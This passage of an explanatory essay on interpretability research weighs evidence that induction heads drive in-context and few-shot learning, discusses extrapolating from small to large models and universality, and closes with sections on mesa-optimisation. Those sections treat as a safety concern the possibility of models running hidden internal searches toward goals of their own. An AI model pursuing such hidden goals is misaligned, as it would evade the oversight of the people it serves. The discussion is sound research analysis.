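The billion-parameter models got only 4–6% of translations right on average, and 1–2% of synonyms, so the experiment mostly concerns the beginnings of few-shot learning. More capable models might use induction in ways that these could not. The main comparison also used only one run of each kind. The two further pairs of runs showed the same patterns, but they used different hardware and numerical precision and stopped after 18,000 steps.

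HAPAX also weakened induction without abolishing it, and copying partly recovered during training. The HAPAX model's accuracy on random sequences was 86% below the ordinary model's after 5,000 steps and 66% below it at the end. Some prefix matching may not depend on a reward for copying. When Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head and inserted it into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. An untrained head can thus have a slight tendency towards induction once it receives information about previous tokens.

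The more serious gap is that HAPAX leaves only exact repeats out of the loss, so a model can still be rewarded for fuzzy induction, the matching of similar words that the 2022 hypothesis depends on to explain translation. A stricter version also left out pairs of similar tokens, such as a word with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and reduced copying by 89%. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded.

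This could mean that looser matching contributes to few-shot learning, or that the model did worse because it lost more than half of its training signal. Translation accuracy rose to 7.9%, which makes it unlikely that the stricter rule removed something translation needs. However, the rule treated only about four other tokens as similar to any given token, so it probably missed many translations.

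### Giving models more induction

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, we might expect models with more of them to do better. Researchers have a surprising degree of control over how many form. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. They estimated how each head would respond if a given token had slightly more weight in training, and looked for the main patterns in these responses. One pattern corresponded to tokens that complete repeated pairs. They then trained four new models at each of four settings, giving these tokens zero, one, two or four times their usual weight in the loss.

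Almost no induction heads formed with zero weight. They formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores when the weight was doubled or quadrupled. Models with the usual weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weight often had three. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repeated pairs in the training text determine whether induction heads form. But Wang and Murfet didn't measure few-shot accuracy in their induction experiment, so it can't show whether the extra heads helped with few-shot tasks.

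Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, measured induction-head activity and few-shot accuracy in models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. They added short snippets to the training text while keeping the total computation the same. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by a copy, and other versions used reversed copies or a mixture of the two. The snippets increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy. On standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model with snippets scored 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for the one trained only on ordinary text. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best.

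Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer also caused the largest relative drop in few-shot accuracy in the models trained only on ordinary text. The snippets seem to have produced more induction heads without making the models depend on them more. This suggests that high prefix-matching scores alone are not enough for few-shot learning. It doesn't rule out a benefit from the induction heads that ordinary text produces, because practice at copying random tokens may produce heads that are not much use for anything else.

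### Inherited induction heads

Growing a model by copying its own layers is another way to give it additional induction heads. Kapl and colleagues grew a model by adding copies of four existing layers at a time, and each copy then trained separately.

The 12 strongest induction heads in the final model trace back to four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the 12 came from two heads in the third layer that already had high prefix-matching scores before the first copying. Six of the 12 strongest FV heads also came from two ancestors, but their FV scores developed later.

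The grown model relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues removed a large share of these heads, the grown model's few-shot score and token-loss difference both fell further than the ordinary model's, although FV heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. The grown model also benefited more from examples in the prompt. With eight examples, it was about 7% ahead of the ordinary model on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and its lead was smaller with fewer examples.

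This is some of the best evidence that early induction heads could help few-shot learning, but growing a model changes much more than its induction heads. Kapl and colleagues also trained smaller models to classify images from labelled examples, with new labels in every sequence. A grown model learned this sooner than an ordinary 12-layer model, but so did an ordinary four-layer model. Part of the advantage may therefore come from starting with a shallow model rather than from inheriting particular heads.

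### Needed, helpful or merely earlier

The HAPAX results make it unlikely that few-shot learning on abstractive tasks depends on the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. It might still depend on a few weak ones, or on fuzzy matching. Tracing a HAPAX model's FV heads back through training could test this. If those heads also showed some prefix matching before they became FV heads, a weaker version of the precursor conjecture could still be true.

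Induction heads could also help in ordinary training without being necessary. A model may build its FV heads out of induction heads when it has plenty of them, and in some other way when it doesn't. There is some sign of this difference in Şahin and colleagues' results, where removing two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as more of these heads were removed. But if induction heads helped much with abstractive few-shot learning, ordinary training should have produced it sooner or better than HAPAX did, and there is little evidence of either.

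In models of up to about 3 billion parameters, induction heads most likely just come earlier, for the most part. Extractive tasks are different because they involve copying, and the HAPAX models were much worse at them. Some of that drop in performance probably came from training that discouraged repetition, not only from the missing heads.

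## What the case shows about reasoning from small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models and mostly correlational evidence for large ones. The last of their six arguments tries to bridge the gap by extrapolation. Olsson and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. In small transformers, especially attention-only ones, induction heads produce most of the in-context learning, as measured by token-loss difference.
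2. Small and large models look alike on all the measurements made on both. If they have more than one layer, they go through the phase change, gain about the same token-loss difference, follow similar paths during training and form induction heads.
3. If the mechanism were different in large models, some measurement should have shown a sign of it.
4. So induction heads probably produce most of the in-context learning in large models too.

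They called this inference a matter of judgement and warned that large models often behave very differently from small ones. The largest models in which they removed heads had roughly 42 million parameters, about one three-hundredth of the 13 billion in their largest model.

Large models also have far more combinations of other heads that could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, which is the alternative Olsson and colleagues found most compelling. Their two-layer models have 144 possible pairs of heads in different layers, while the 40-layer model has about 1.25 million. Induction heads could therefore account for a smaller share of in-context learning in a large model, even if they work just as they do in a small one.

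### Existence, mechanism, timing and share

The argument from small models to large ones can involve four separate claims: that induction heads exist in large models, that they work the same way there, that they form at the same stage of training, and that they account for the same share of in-context learning.

Induction heads clearly exist in large models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, another open model. In one head of the largest GPT-2, almost every token in a repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time. Crosbie and Shutova later found strong induction heads in Llama-3-8B.

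How induction heads work in large models is less certain, because more than one circuit can pass the usual behavioural test. Literal copying appears in large models as it does in small ones, but the proposal that the heads also match meanings, not just tokens, is still unconfirmed.

The timing carried over well among models with similar training. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured attention to the preceding token, the pattern that defines the previous-token heads in an induction circuit. He used four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and nine training runs of each. The pattern usually emerged after about 2 billion tokens. Its strength over the course of training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The heads formed slightly earlier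 and became stronger in the larger models. But the Pythia models share their training data and batch size, which could explain the similar timing whatever role the heads play.

In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on FV heads, so the share of in-context learning that induction heads account for in small models did not carry over on this measure. Researchers have not established what share induction heads account for in large models when in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference.

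It is much harder to extrapolate the share of in-context learning that induction heads explain than to extrapolate their existence, because the share depends on everything else the model has learned. Suppose a small model answers 10% of few-shot queries correctly, all by copying, while a large model answers 70% correctly, with 10 percentage points from copying. Induction heads contribute the same 10 points in both models, but their share of the accuracy falls from all of it to one seventh.

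The 2022 hypothesis concerned how much of in-context learning induction heads account for, and the only estimate for large models came from timing. Olsson and colleagues noted that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change, and that one might "naively" attribute that share to induction heads.

### Where the inference was weak

Similar measurements are evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that a different mechanism would have made them differ. In terms of odds,

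odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(alike | same mechanism) / P(alike | different mechanism)

If measurements of small and large models have a 0.9 probability of looking alike when the models share a mechanism and a 0.1 probability when they don't, similar measurements multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by nine. If the probability without a shared mechanism is 0.8 instead, they multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

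The second probability was likely high here. The bump in training loss, the token-loss difference and the path through training all summarize the loss on ordinary text, so they are not independent checks. The prefix-matching score is a separate measurement, but it shows only that induction heads are present.

Repeated text also has a large effect on these losses. Without the passages where copying works, Şahin and colleagues found no sudden jump in token-loss difference. Any two models that copy well will look similar on a measure that mainly reflects copying, even if they differ in what else they can do with their context.

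Such a measure could miss a new mechanism like FV heads. In the Pythia models, these heads appeared long after the point where token-loss difference had levelled off in Olsson and colleagues' models. Comparing different models is indirect evidence, but it suggests that the 2022 measurements showed no sign of a change because none of them tracked the ability that FV heads support.

Olsson and colleagues suggested a slightly different alternative, that the rival heads might form during the phase change. They came closer to this one when they cautioned more generally that a constant score doesn't mean the mechanisms behind it stay constant.

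Later ablations had a different problem, because induction scores and FV scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did little harm in larger models if they kept the top FV heads, and they warn that correlated mechanisms can lead to "illusory explanations". Their criticism applies to the case for induction heads in few-shot learning, not to the 2022 paper, which did not ablate large models.

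### What the 2022 paper got right

Olsson and colleagues specified their measure of in-context learning, and their claim has held up much better on that measure, since the HAPAX experiment links the jump in token-loss difference to copying. They also called their evidence indirect.

Some later accounts dropped these qualifications. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, an overview from July 2026, still presents induction heads as an explanation of how large models learn new tasks from a prompt. The evidence for the hypothesis is weakest for this kind of learning, known as few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues are partly responsible for this reading, since they wrote of "all in-context learning" and expected the two measures to correlate on average.

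### A case where small models were a better guide

Tigges and colleagues had more success extrapolating across model sizes. They studied four tasks in the Pythia models: completing the sentence about John and Mary with the right name, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model and training snapshot, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

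They worked out the algorithm for the John and Mary task in a model with 160 million parameters. One group of heads, which includes induction heads, detects the repeated name. A second group uses this information to steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the other name to the output. They then measured what share of the relevant effect went through each step in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act most directly on the output.

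The details varied more. The larger models used heads that detect duplicate tokens, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Heads that suppress copying helped the Pythia models choose the right name, although earlier research found that they hurt another model's performance on the same task. Heads that do the same thing in two models can therefore have opposite effects on the models' answers.

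This is a better basis for extrapolation than the one available in 2022, because the researchers measured the importance of each step at several sizes and not just whether the heads were present. But their tasks were easy enough that all but the weakest model reached about the same final performance, so larger models had no obvious need for a new method. Few-shot accuracy rises strongly with size, which leaves much more room for a new method. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't solve, may show different trends, and that they studied only one model family. It seems reasonable to trust small models more as guides to abilities they already have than to abilities that appear or greatly improve with size.

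### Universality

Universality is the idea that different models learn the same circuits, and much interpretability research depends on some version of it. Olsson and colleagues quote a comparison with anatomy: if every species had an unrelated anatomy, we would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may represent information differently, from strong universality, in which the representations converge too. According to the survey, the weak version is better supported, because similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models, while the evidence for shared representations relies on fragile measures of similarity. If only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not transfer to another.

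Weak universality also has exceptions. Li and Webb's small transformers learned the ABA task without the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B, although Li and Webb trained their models only on that task.

Whether two networks count as similar can depend on how researchers compare them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that networks trained on the same modular addition problems (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) have representations with an equivalent geometry, although some researchers had concluded that the networks learned entirely different circuits. Universality may therefore still hold. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separate training runs of the same small models and found that their features match only after a rotation. If this is right, methods that work on activations should transfer between models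 better than methods that work on weights, once researchers correct for the rotation.

Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism might correspond across models: what it does, where it is, when it develops, how it relates to other components, and which region of the weights or activations it occupies. Trott considers induction heads a promising example because they seem to correspond in the first four ways. But the claim about position is doubtful. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, while in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the layers.

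None of the five covers how much a mechanism contributes. Two models could match in all five ways and still rely on induction heads to very different degrees. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality, but they mainly found a change in relative importance, which is compatible with the same kinds of head recurring across most models.

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models trained on code, argues that researchers too often treat universality as a single yes-or-no question. It measured how much each model shares between languages and found that the ranking was similar across models but the amounts differed. The induction-head case is another reason to ask about amounts separately.

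### What the majority claim meant for safety

Olsson and colleagues discussed the safety problem of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own internal search in pursuit of a goal. In-context learning is relevant because a long prompt can change a model's behaviour after training has finished. If a model did hidden optimisation of this kind, in-context learning would be an obvious way for it to happen.

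In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues offered some reassurance, writing that induction heads seemed to be the primary mechanism of in-context learning, "at least in small models", and that they had not observed any evidence of mesa-optimisers. But they had not run tests designed to find mesa-optimisers, and measuring average loss or prefix matching would not distinguish a model that contains an internal search from one that doesn't. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which would leave less for other mechanisms to explain.

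Even if the claim were true, it would offer limited reassurance. A mechanism responsible for 80% of the token-loss difference would leave 20% unexplained, and a dangerous computation might affect only a few unusual prompts and hardly change the average loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that it is often hard to tell whether an identified mechanism is sufficient or only one of several. To conclude that a model contains no mesa-optimiser, we would need to know about its other mechanisms too.

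The majority claim fails for few-shot accuracy, which further weakens the reassurance for large models. But this failure isn't evidence that large models contain mesa-optimisers. As far as researchers can tell, FV heads carry information about the task to later layers, and no evidence suggests that they search for a goal.

### Inferring gradient descent from small models

At about the same time, other researchers used small models to argue for a kind of mesa-optimisation. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer without the softmax can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The examples in the prompt are pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and the task is to find a matrix W such that Wx gives the right output for a new input x. If W starts at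 zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

prediction = (η / N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. An attention head can compute this by scoring each example on how well its input matches the query, and adding up the outputs in proportion to the scores. For example, suppose the prompt shows that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives 4, and η/N is 1. For the query (1, 0.5), the prediction is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, which is correct if the rule is twice the first number plus four times the second.

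The researchers trained a layer of this kind on many such problems, and its predictions almost exactly matched those of gradient descent. They called the trained models mesa-optimisers and suggested that induction heads could be a special case. If each xᵢ in the formula identifies a token and yᵢ the token that followed it, xᵢ · x is 1 for earlier copies of the current token and 0 for all others, so the sum returns whatever followed those copies, as an induction head would.

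On this broad definition, the models in which Olsson and colleagues saw no mesa-optimisers may have contained many of them. But the calculation does nothing more than fit the examples in the prompt. The safety concern is about models that pursue goals of their own, and one step of this formula gives little reason to expect such goals.

Von Oswald and colleagues also reasoned from small models to large ones. They expected their results on simplified attention-only models to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", but they still hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. They had explicitly trained the small models to learn from examples, so in a later study, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained models only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Early layers combined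 each item with the one before it, much as in an induction circuit, and later layers did something close to gradient descent.

The result may depend on the artificial data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer learns to do one step of gradient descent if its training data meets a certain condition, but that in general it does not learn ordinary gradient descent.

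Evidence from a real language model is less favourable. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that transformers can do mesa-optimisation in controlled experiments, but leaves open whether training on language produces it.

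The gradient-descent account has less support in large models than the induction-head account, since large models do at least contain induction heads. The LLaMA-7B results count against ordinary gradient descent as an explanation of few-shot learning, but they don't rule out other kinds of internal optimisation. Researchers would have to test for those directly in large models.
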